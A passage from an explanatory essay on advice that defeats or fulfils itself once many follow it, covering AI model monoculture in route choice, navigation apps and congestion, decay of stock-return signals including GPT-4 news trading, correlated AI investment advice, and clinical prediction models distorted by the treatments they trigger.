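With 50 drivers and q = ½, the formula gives 60.8 minutes, so identical drivers do well if each one in effect tosses a coin. With q = 0.04, it gives 94 minutes. The last term shrinks as the audience grows, so for a million drivers the result depends almost entirely on how close q is to one half. In a varied population, a message that attracts some people and repels others may leave the average unchanged. Copies of one model share a single q, and one sentence moved it from 0.54 to 0.04. This account fits the experiment, but Ezaki and colleagues did not vary the diversity of their human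 groups, so they can't show that diversity kept those groups in balance.

Algorithmic monoculture means that many people rely on the same model or on very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied it mainly in hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, and showed that employers who all adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each employer used before. Every employer then overlooks the same good candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan give conditions under which this can happen and stress that it doesn't always.

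An agent could avoid the crowd if it could deliberately choose differently from its copies. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some subjects only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for giving the same answer as another subject, and some were rewarded for giving a different one. When rewarded for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

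The models often described the right strategy for differing, which was to pick something obscure, but their copies used the same idea of what is obscure. Ballestero and colleagues reduced the clashes by pairing different models, giving the agents different personas, raising the randomness setting, or telling each model to list many valid answers and then pick one at random. People were still better at differing than the models, even when the models ran at extreme randomness settings. Routes are harder than cities in one respect, because with only two roads there is no obscure option and the agents have to divide themselves evenly.

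Some recent work on hiring finds less cause for concern. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one shared algorithm could combine many separate estimates of each candidate, and could match the results of a diverse market by simulating it. In its comparisons, a shared algorithm built this way did best, followed closely by a mix of different algorithms and then by an ordinary shared one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers rely on advice, and concludes that this reliance poses no grave risk in markets that fit its model.

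The argument about simulation applies to roads better than the reassurance does. A single navigation service that sends half the drivers down each road is a monoculture, and it meets the obedience condition. The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment shared a model, but each chose alone, from nearly the same information, and nothing assigned them to different roads.

### Navigation apps in real cities

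Navigation apps already give route advice on a large scale. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) reports over 2 billion monthly users worldwide for Google Maps, and 730 million in 2022 for Gaode Map in China. Users take different trips, so an app rarely gives a whole city the same advice, but many users still compete for the same few roads.

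Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They took trips from the GPS records of private vehicles and requested routes for them from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They then raised the share of drivers who followed an app from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The remaining drivers took roughly the fastest route, with some random error to imitate imperfect knowledge.

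When few drivers used a navigation app, traffic spread over slightly more roads than before. Once adoption passed about 25–50%, depending on the city and the app, traffic began to concentrate on fewer roads. When every driver used the same app, the number of road segments in use fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7% in Milan and 10–14% in Rome. Motorways and other large roads make up about 6% of the network, but in Milan their share of emissions rose from 10% to 26%.

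Concentration did not always make things worse. In light traffic, the apps usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and more adoption generally meant a larger reduction. In heavy traffic the result depended on the city:

- In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them, because they moved traffic onto large roads that had been fairly quiet.
- In Florence, the benefit peaked when 70–80% of drivers followed an app, and then shrank as the main alternative road filled up.
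- In Rome, the apps sent more cars onto roads that were already busy. The best level of adoption ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's fuel-saving routes, and high use of Bing Maps raised emissions to as much as 9% above the level with no app at all.

The fuel-saving service followed much the same pattern as the others, so choosing a more fuel-efficient route for each driver did not guarantee lower fuel use across the city.

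These figures measure emissions, which reflect congestion but are not the same as travel time. Cornacchia and colleagues also requested routes for future dates, so the simulated apps' recommendations reflected typical traffic and could not respond to jams that the advice had caused. Real apps use live data and should avoid some of those jams. But live data can also cause problems if many drivers respond to the same reading at once, as the agents did when each reacted to yesterday's journey.

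*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City by researchers at Google, reached a more favourable result. In the simulation, users of the app saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their emissions on average. Those whom the app moved to a different route saved 12.5% and 3.4%. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were quieter, and Arora and colleagues expected greater emissions savings as congestion returned. The Italian results suggest that this would depend on how many drivers use the app and whether the alternative roads have room. The averages also cover only the app's users and exclude effects on everyone else.

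Route advice also affects drivers and residents on the roads that receive the diverted traffic. In a simulation in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), growing app use moved cars off the motorway until the alternative routes took just as long, which happened when about 17% of drivers used an app. At that point no driver could save time by changing route, but the diverted cars were now on city streets with traffic lights and stop signs, which handle through traffic less efficiently.

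Such effects are hard to measure on real roads because drivers who ignore an app share the roads with those who follow it. If an app steered half of a city's drivers away from a jam, the other half would also travel faster, so comparing the two halves would miss much of the benefit. Google Research therefore changed the advice for a whole city at a time in a six-month experiment in ten large US cities. On alternate days, Google Maps preferred routes that avoided selected congested stretches, provided those routes took about as long. The experiment tested a change in the advice, whereas the simulations vary the share of drivers who receive it.

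### When extra information slows the informed drivers

Advice can harm its audience even when nobody could do better by ignoring it. In 1968, Dietrich Braess described the paradox that a new road can make every driver's journey longer. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, found in simulations that this can still happen when drivers use information like that from modern navigation apps. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, asked whether telling drivers about an existing road they didn't know can slow them down.

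One of their examples shows that they can. Expressed in minutes and cars, it involves 4,250 drivers who travel from a suburb to a city, either on a motorway or through a village.

| Road | Connects | Minutes when x thousand cars use it |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Suburb and city | 20x |
| Main road | Suburb and village | 15 + 20x |
| Lane | Suburb and village | 10x |
| Narrow road | Village and city | 80x/3 |
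| Wide road | Village and city | 40 |

At first, 3,250 commuters know the motorway, the main road and the narrow road. The other 1,000 drivers are locals, who know the motorway, the lane and the wide road. In equilibrium, 2,500 commuters take the motorway and 750 go through the village by the main road and the narrow road. All the locals use the lane and the wide road. Every journey takes 50 minutes.

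The commuters now learn about the lane from an app. The first one to try it reaches the village in 10 minutes and the city 20 minutes later, which saves 20 minutes. More commuters follow, and both the lane and the narrow road fill up. The locals find their lane slower and move to the motorway. Traffic settles with 1,500 commuters on the lane and the narrow road, and 1,750 commuters and all the locals on the motorway. Every journey now takes 55 minutes, which is five minutes longer than the commuters took before they learned about the lane.

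No commuter can save time by ignoring the app. The motorway takes 55 minutes, and so does the old route through the village, because the narrow road takes 40 minutes even though the main road is now empty. The lane ends up no worse than these alternatives, so the recommendation to use it meets the obedience condition and is not self-defeating in the strict sense. The commuters would still be better off if the app had never mentioned the lane. Checking that each driver does best by following the advice therefore does not show that the advice helps them.

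Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out which road networks can never produce the paradox. A network is independent if every route through it includes at least one road that no other route uses. Two parallel roads are the simplest example. If a network is independent, or consists of independent networks joined end to end, telling one group of drivers about more roads can never slow that group down. In every other network, some combination of travel-time rules produces the paradox. The village network is one of these, because each road through the village belongs to two possible routes.

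They infer that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice, since few real road networks are so simple. Their theorem shows only that it can occur on more complex networks, and how often it does depends on how quickly each road slows down as it fills. They also prove that, in the worst case, traffic is no more inefficient when drivers have unequal knowledge of the roads than when all drivers know every road and each chooses the fastest route for themselves.

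## Investment advice that loses its value as more people follow it

Investors who follow a tip close the gap between an asset's price and its value that made the tip profitable, much as drivers directed to an empty road fill it. Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can study this process over decades, although they rarely know who acted on which advice.

### How trading removes a signal

Suppose a share trades at $100, and a newsletter correctly predicts that it will be worth $110 when the company publishes its accounts next month. Each subscriber who acts on this buys 1,000 shares, which raises the price by ten cents because the buyer has to offer a little more to find the next seller.

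1. The first subscriber pays about $100 a share and makes about $10,000.
2. After 50 purchases the price is $105, so the next subscriber makes about half as much.
3. After 100 purchases the price is $110, and the advice to buy is worth nothing.

The forecast of $110 was right, as in Harari's oil example, but the profit went to whoever acted first. If trading costs $1 a share, buyers stop when the price reaches $109, which leaves it $1 below the forecast.

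Followers can also push the price above the $110 that the share is worth. If 150 subscribers place orders overnight and all pay the opening price, that price is $115 and each loses $5 a share. An investor who knows the share's value can refuse to pay more, but one who was told only to buy doesn't know what price is too high.

### Why some profit has to remain

The newsletter also had to pay someone to value the company. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that this cost prevents trading from removing every opportunity for profit. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would profit from research, so people would stop paying for it and prices would no longer reflect what it reveals. The paper therefore proposed an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices only partly reflect what research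 reveals, and investors recover the cost of research by trading on the remaining errors.

Suppose that research costs each investor $10,000 a year, and that when n investors do it, each makes

50,000 − 400n dollars

before paying for it. With 100 researchers, each makes exactly enough to cover the cost. With 125, they have competed away every pricing error, and each loses the $10,000 they spent. Some of them give up, prices become less accurate, and research starts to pay again.

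"Do your own research and trade on it" is therefore good advice if 100 of these investors follow it but self-defeating if 125 do. The opposite advice can also defeat itself. If everyone accepted that markets are efficient and gave up research, the first person to resume it would make almost $50,000.

If an AI model cuts the cost of the research to $2,000, 120 investors will do it, and each one's earnings before costs will fall from $10,000 to $2,000. Prices become more accurate, but the typical researcher still only breaks even. Berk and Green reached a similar conclusion about investment funds in 2004. As *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) summarises it, money flows into a source of unusually high returns until investors only break even.

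### Stock predictors before and after publication

Finance journals publish a lot of this kind of advice by reporting characteristics that predict which shares will do well. For example, companies that invest heavily have tended to earn lower returns afterwards. An investor can use such a predictor by buying shares with high predicted returns and selling short those with low ones, which means borrowing the shares, selling them, and buying them back later.

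*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines the returns from 97 published predictors in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the time from then until publication, and the time after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original study would therefore earn 0.74% in the second period and 0.42% after publication.

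The middle period, after the original data end but before publication, helps to separate the effect of luck from the effect of investors trading on the research. Researchers who test many characteristics will find some that worked only by luck, and these stop working as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone publishes them. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop in this period as the most that luck could explain. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points after publication to investors who read the research and traded on it.

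Other results fit this account. Returns fell the most after publication for the predictors with the highest original returns, which would attract the most money. Returns were higher among risky and rarely traded shares, where buying on a signal is more expensive. Portfolios based on a predictor began to move more closely with those based on other published predictors, as they would if the same investors had started to trade them all.

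Stock-return predictors that nobody had published faded about as much as published ones. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) used a computer to calculate about 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory about which ones should matter. They selected the ratios whose average return was more than twice its standard error and compared them with about 200 published predictors over the same years. After the original sample period, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns on average and the computer-generated ratios kept 51%. Both groups declined at a similar speed, mostly in the first five years.

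This weakens the case that publication caused the decline but does not rule that out. The ratios with the strongest results concerned the same things as the published research, such as investment, share issues and inventories. Investors who traded on a published predictor would have bought many of the same shares that ranked well on a similar unpublished ratio, reducing that ratio's returns too. Professional investors can also find a pattern themselves and trade on it until it disappears, without telling anyone.

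The timing of the decline suggests that access to data and cheap trading mattered. Chen and colleagues took the ratios that had worked best between 1963 and 1980 and tracked their returns afterwards. The returns did not decline on average between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40% as large as in the original period. Other researchers have attributed the later fall to the internet and to investors learning from academic papers, both of which would have let more people act on the same patterns.

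Some practitioners report a faster decline. *AlphaAgent* (2025) tracked a widely used public collection of trading signals for Chinese shares over five years. The correlation between the signals' forecasts and later returns started low and fell to almost zero. *AlphaAgent* attributes this to crowding by investors who use the same signals. It also presents a language-model system that looks for less familiar signals, and those held up better.

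*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) notes that falling returns are consistent with crowding but don't prove that it is the cause. These studies compare one period with another. Unlike the Danish job-advice trial, none of them could randomly vary the size of the audience.

### A formula that traders first made more accurate

Trading on a theory can also make the theory more accurate. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes such a case in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, given the share's current price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and how much the share's price varies.

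An options exchange opened in Chicago in the same year, and at first its prices often differed from the formula's. Traders began carrying sheets of prices calculated from the formula. They bought options priced below the sheet values and sold those priced above them, which moved market prices towards the calculated ones. By the early 1980s, market prices closely matched the formula's.

Option prices stopped matching the formula after the stock-market crash of October 1987. Since then, options that pay out after a large fall in prices have usually cost more than the formula implies. MacKenzie suggests that the theory's popularity may have contributed. Large investors had adopted "portfolio insurance", a strategy derived from the same ideas, which required them to sell more as prices fell, and their selling may have deepened the crash. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) summarises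 MacKenzie's finding by saying that the model's adoption made it more accurate, but only for a time.

Reactions to the theory probably explain only part of what happened in either period. Trading became cheaper in the 1970s, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumption that trading costs nothing. The crash also reminded investors that sudden large falls happen, and they might have paid more for protection afterwards whatever had caused the crash.

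During the first period, the formula's self-fulfilling forecast made the advice based on it self-defeating. As the formula's prices became more accurate, fewer options were priced below them, so the advice to buy such options became less useful.

### Stock tips from GPT-4

Language models can now find and interpret trading signals for anyone who asks. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could do this from news headlines. The October 2025 revision covers 4,123 American shares from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it should not have included the price movements being predicted.

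GPT-4 judged whether each headline was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price. It identified the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but that reaction came too quickly for anyone to trade on. Prices then tended to drift in the same direction for another day or two. Buying on good overnight news and selling short on bad news earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs.

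Lopez-Lira and Tang measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which compares profit with risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe investment) / standard deviation of returns

The annual ratio is the daily ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, about 252. The strategy's ratio over the whole period was 2.97, which is extremely high, since the long-run figure for the American stock market is well below 1. But the strategy's ratio fell steadily. The last column of the table gives a rough margin of error, 1 divided by the square root of the number of years of data.

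| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The total fall of 5.32 is about twice its standard error of 2.5, so it is unlikely to be chance, although some of the individual steps could be. Lopez-Lira and Tang think investors' growing use of language models may have caused the fall by helping them react to news sooner. Monthly visits to ChatGPT rose from about 152 million in November 2022 to over 1.5 billion by the end of 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence "suggestive" and accept that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

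The timing only partly supports them. More than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI didn't launch ChatGPT until the end of November 2022 or release GPT-4 until March 2023, so ChatGPT's users can't have caused most of it. Some of the early decline could still reflect AI use, because hedge funds were already adopting other language models in 2022, according to research that Lopez-Lira and Tang cite.

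There is better evidence that investors started to trade as a language model would recommend. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that compared investors' trades with AI judgments of the news. Before ChatGPT's launch, those judgments matched the trades of short sellers but not those of retail investors, who are individuals investing their own money. Afterwards, they matched retail trades more closely and short sellers' trades less. The research does not show that the new trades removed the profit.

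GPT-4 might also have become less useful over time because it had no information about companies and events after its training. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) reduced this problem by retraining a different forecasting model, TimesFM, every week on the latest twelve months of data. TimesFM's Sharpe ratio still declined from early 2023 to early 2025. The ratio did not change suddenly when the developers published either version of TimesFM, so the model's release alone does not explain the decline. The decline would fit with investors in general using information more quickly.

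A strategy can also appear to decay because it was never as good as it looked. Some models' training data includes the outcomes they are supposed to predict, so their advantage shrinks when they are tested on dates after that data ends. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) uses such a drop as a warning sign of this bias. Lopez-Lira and Tang guarded against it by starting their test after GPT-4's training data ended, though that would not catch any later text that had slipped into the data. A strategy can also look better than it is when researchers try many and report only the best. When *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) corrected for both problems, none of its active strategies kept an advantage in a market where professional traders compete intensely.

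Trading costs matter even more to someone following the tips. Lopez-Lira and Tang think that only investors with very low costs, such as professional market makers, could have profited from the strategy. For most people the advice would have been poor even if nobody else had followed it, so its failure would not make it self-defeating.

Meng and Chen offer a theory of how AI use could shorten the life of a signal. In their model, "alpha", the return beyond what an investor would earn for taking ordinary market risk, loses half its value after

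ln 2 / (θ + δ) months

where θ is the rate at which the signal would fade anyway, and δ is the extra rate caused by AI-driven trading. With θ = 0.012 and no AI, the half-life is about 58 months. When 70% of institutions use AI and their signals are fairly similar, it falls to about 18 months. Meng and Chen checked the model against simulated portfolios and returns, which they adjusted to resemble real ones. The 18 months is therefore an illustration of the theory, not a measurement of how long signals last.

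### When many investors ask the same AI

The newsletter's subscribers competed for a real bargain, but investors who rely on the same AI may also share its mistakes. When a thousand people misread a company in different ways, many of their errors cancel out, but a shared error pushes the price in one direction.

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, looked for such effects during the 21 full ChatGPT outages that occurred in American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. The outages lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours. For 2,340 shares popular with retail investors, the study compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. OpenAI's reports gave causes for 11 of the outages, such as software bugs and power failures, and none of these causes had any obvious connection with the stock market.

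| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Number of retail trades | −6.3% |
| Volatility of share prices | −9.0% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared across an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared across the market | −27.5% |

Shares also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. The strongest common movement explained 20.8% of the variation in returns within an industry when ChatGPT was available and 14.1% during outages. Across the whole market, the figures were 17.0% and 11.4%. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed during outages, which made trading cheaper. Xiaoxue He argues that ChatGPT gives many retail investors similar views, so their individual errors produce a shared movement instead of cancelling out.

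In the same study, when ChatGPT was available and retail investors sold a share heavily, its price tended to keep falling for about 15 minutes and then to rise again over the next three to five days. Investors who joined the selling would on average have done better to wait. If ChatGPT prompted them to sell, and selling would have been right for a few investors acting alone, then its advice was self-defeating.

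The evidence that ChatGPT caused these reversals is weak. Individual investors were overreacting long before it existed, so the case depends on whether the pattern changed during outages. The estimates suggest that it did, but most are only 1.7 to 1.9 times their standard errors, and the five-day estimate is 1.1 times, while researchers usually require about 2. One set of estimates for how closely shares moved together is similarly borderline. No comparable reversal followed waves of buying, and outages didn't significantly change how far retail trading leaned towards buying or selling.

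The fall in volatility is statistically stronger but surprisingly large for a 5.6% drop in retail volume. The sample's 1.56 million observations come from only 21 outages, so a few quiet afternoons could strongly affect the market-wide figures. The study also had no data on individual accounts or ChatGPT's answers, so it can't show that anyone who asked about a share then sold it.

Other research on interruptions to ChatGPT is more favourable to it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that during ChatGPT outages, trading fell most in companies with recent news, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to understand the news. Xiaoxue He reports that their study found ChatGPT led to better-informed trading. He also reports that a study of Italy's temporary ban found that investors' holdings became more alike and their portfolios more volatile without ChatGPT. A two-hour outage and a ban of several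 weeks could have different effects. Investors could also be better informed individually while making more of the same mistakes as each other.

Using several AI models might not provide much variety. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American shares between February and November 2026. When all three made a recommendation about the same share, they all said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By Zhang's formula, three advisers with error correlation ρ are worth

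3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent advisers, which here comes to 1.03. A majority vote of the three was right 59.9% of the time, but would have been right 64.9% of the time if their errors had been independent.

The models' agreement almost guarantees the high correlation, because three identical recommendations on one share are right or wrong together. The comparison leaves out days when a model recommended holding, so it overstates how often the models agreed. One researcher chose the shares, most of which were in technology companies. Still, an investor who treated three "buy" recommendations as three separate opinions would have been badly misled.

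### AI traders in laboratory and simulated markets

Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents follow one another when they trade for themselves. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment in which financial professionals traded an imaginary asset. Its price began at 50, and its true value was either 0 or 100. Each trader saw earlier trades and received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Herding meant following the majority of earlier trades regardless of the clue.

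Language models herded less than the professionals. In the basic version, the professionals herded in about 5% of decisions and the models never did. In a second version, the asset's value might not have changed, and the market maker adjusted the price slowly because he didn't know whether it had. The models followed their private clues in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals, and again never herded.

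The models lost money by doing this, because following the crowd is sometimes profitable in the second version. In one case, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. A model valued the asset at 70 if its clue was good and 30 if it was bad, ignoring the information in the earlier trades. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way. When Hansen and Lee guided the models towards the most profitable decisions, the models herded 47% of the time.

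These results are compatible with the outage study. Each agent in the laboratory had its own clue, whereas people who ask ChatGPT about the same company may all receive much the same answer, so they can make identical trades without looking at what others are doing. The models in the laboratory were also fairly old, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and small details affected their decisions. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the clue fell from 99% to 51%.

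Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what happens when AI traders do share information. They first gave seven models the same 64 market situations, and found that more capable models behaved more alike even after allowing for their response to the asset's true value. The variance of the average error among N such traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the correlation between traders. More traders shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. In these tests one model's error had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010.

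Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which the asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the value more closely as AI traders replaced random traders. But when every AI trader also read eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error in an all-AI market rose to five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

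The comments were extreme, since real news is rarely unanimous and false for so long. But the experiment shows that the same similarity can make prices more or less accurate, depending on the information the traders share.

AI traders can also produce bubbles without any false news. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed 15 language models in markets where six agents forecast an asset's price and the price depended on their forecasts:

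price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

A constant forecast comes exactly true only if it is 60, because (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so a forecast that is far too high appears nearly correct. Each round closes less than 5% of the gap to 60, and agents who expect a rising price to keep rising can easily outweigh that correction.

Some models settled on a price of 60, while others drove it above 300. In markets that mixed models, the same set-up could produce a stable price in one run and repeated bubbles in another. Advanced models that would have stayed near 60 when trading only with copies of themselves began to follow the trend when other agents did. This raised their profits and could make prices more volatile. Advice to buy during such a bubble is self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later, as in Soros's account of property booms.

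Other simulations give conflicting results on how closely the models trade like humans. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders showed many of the habits researchers have found in human investors, and changing their instructions changed how the market behaved. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), notes that models may ignore other traders in one experiment and copy analysts' ratings in another, and that nobody has tested which tendency dominates in live markets.

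A mixture of models can protect against algorithmic monoculture only if the different models trade. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated markets with five agents each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral model families, and changed only the wording of an announcement about job cuts. When the announcement gave just the facts, the Mistral agents traded at 14% of their opportunities and placed 17.5% of the orders. When it also explained what the cuts might mean, they traded at 75% of their opportunities and placed 57% of the orders. The agents as a whole went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

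In another case, the wording of an announcement about raising money again changed which models traded, but their orders offset one another and the balance between buying and selling hardly moved. A regulator who counted the models that firms had installed would have seen the same variety in all of these markets.

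## Warnings that prevent what they predict

A share tip loses its value once enough investors act on it, but a warning can be most valuable when it makes its own forecast false. If doctors are warned that a patient is likely to deteriorate and treat the patient in time, the forecast fails. It would also have failed if the patient had never been in danger, so the outcome alone can't show whether the warning was right. Taleb imagines a warning before 11 September 2001 that would have led to locked cockpit doors and prevented the attack. The same doubt would have remained, because nobody could have pointed to an attack that never happened.

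### The outcome if nobody had acted

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can make a patient's blood pressure collapse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when this is likely to happen within six hours, so that they can give fluids and a steroid. Suppose the model puts 1,000 patients at 40% risk, doctors treat all of them, and the treatment halves the risk. Then 200 patients suffer the collapse instead of 400. A hospital that compares forecasts with outcomes will find that the model predicted twice as many collapses as occurred.

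A poor model combined with a useless treatment would leave exactly the same record.

| | Good model, useful treatment | Poor model, useless treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast risk | 40% | 40% |
| Actual risk without treatment | 40% | 20% |
| Actual risk with treatment | 20% | 20% |
| Cases among 1,000 treated patients | 200 | 200 |
| Cases prevented | 200 | 0 |

The two situations differ only in what would have happened without treatment, which statisticians call a counterfactual outcome. Nobody observed it, because every patient received the treatment. If the hospital had treated a random half of the patients, the 500 treated patients would have had 100 cases in either situation, while the 500 untreated patients would have had 200 in the first and 100 in the second.

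Doctors can't ethically withhold a treatment they know works, so researchers can instead test a model before anyone acts on its predictions. In *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions*, a study of patients with heart failure, researchers kept the predictions from the doctors. This kind of test shows how accurate a model is when nobody responds to it, but not how it will perform once doctors do, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

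When doctors treat only some of the flagged patients, and choose them without regard to how ill they are, the hospital will see

observed rate = risk without treatment × (1 − share treated × share of risk that treatment removes)

If everyone at 40% risk receives a treatment that halves that risk, the observed rate is 20%. If the treatment cuts the risk by 90%, the observed rate is 4%, and the model appears to overestimate risk tenfold. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh made this point in 2019 in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. A model therefore seems to deteriorate faster when its predictions are better and the treatment that follows them is more effective.

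### Retraining on patients whom the model has helped

Hospitals usually respond to a loss of accuracy by retraining the model on recent records. In the sepsis example, those records show that these patients have a 20% risk. If doctors treat only patients at 30% or more, they stop treating these patients after the retraining, and 400 of the next 1,000 collapse. The next retraining restores both the 40% forecast and the treatment. The hospital then alternates between 200 and 400 cases, although keeping the original model would have held the number at 200. Retraining doesn't settle because the doctors act at a threshold, as the authority did on the river.

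I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of problem with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* adds that the researchers compared the mortality models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, so each model flagged nine in ten of the patients who died. They then measured specificity, the share of survivors the model left unflagged.

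- A mortality model that they retrained once after use lost 9–39% of its specificity.
- A new mortality model lost 8–15% when they built it after a kidney-injury model had already been in use.
- When they introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

If a model correctly leaves 800 of every 1,000 survivors unflagged, the worst of these losses, 39%, would reduce that number to 488 and raise false alarms from 200 to 512.

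The second result shows that a model can go wrong even if nobody has acted on its own predictions. Kidney injury can lead to death, so doctors who prevent the injury also prevent some deaths. A mortality model built from those patients' records will learn that the early signs of kidney injury are less dangerous than they are. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid describes the result as "a model-eat-model world". The simulation relied on assumptions about how doctors would react and how much their treatment would help, so it shows how serious the problem could become but doesn't measure it in working hospitals.

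Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of which patients a prediction has affected. Lenert and colleagues would go further and include the treatment in the model, which could give two risk estimates for each sepsis patient, such as 40% without treatment and 20% with it. A low rate among treated patients would no longer lower the estimate for no treatment.

This remedy still needs information about untreated patients. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, new records won't show how flagged patients do without treatment. If doctors leave only the healthiest-looking flagged patients untreated, those patients will do better than the others would have done without treatment, and the model will underestimate the danger. Balcarcel and colleagues therefore prefer data from randomised trials for such models, but note that trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may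 be out of date.

### Accurate models that harm patients

In other cases doctors' reactions make a forecast come true, so a harmful model looks like a good one. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, even though those tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

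Hospitals often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table adds invented survival rates to the example, with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
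|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 200 more patients die within six months, and the model's score improves because the two groups have become easier to tell apart. The opposite happens with the sepsis model, whose score falls when treatment works. Suppose the hospital also has 1,000 patients at 10% risk, whom it leaves untreated. Treating the patients at 40% risk prevents 200 cases but brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

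A change in AUC therefore means little unless we know whom doctors treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting with two kinds of patient, where doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
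| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

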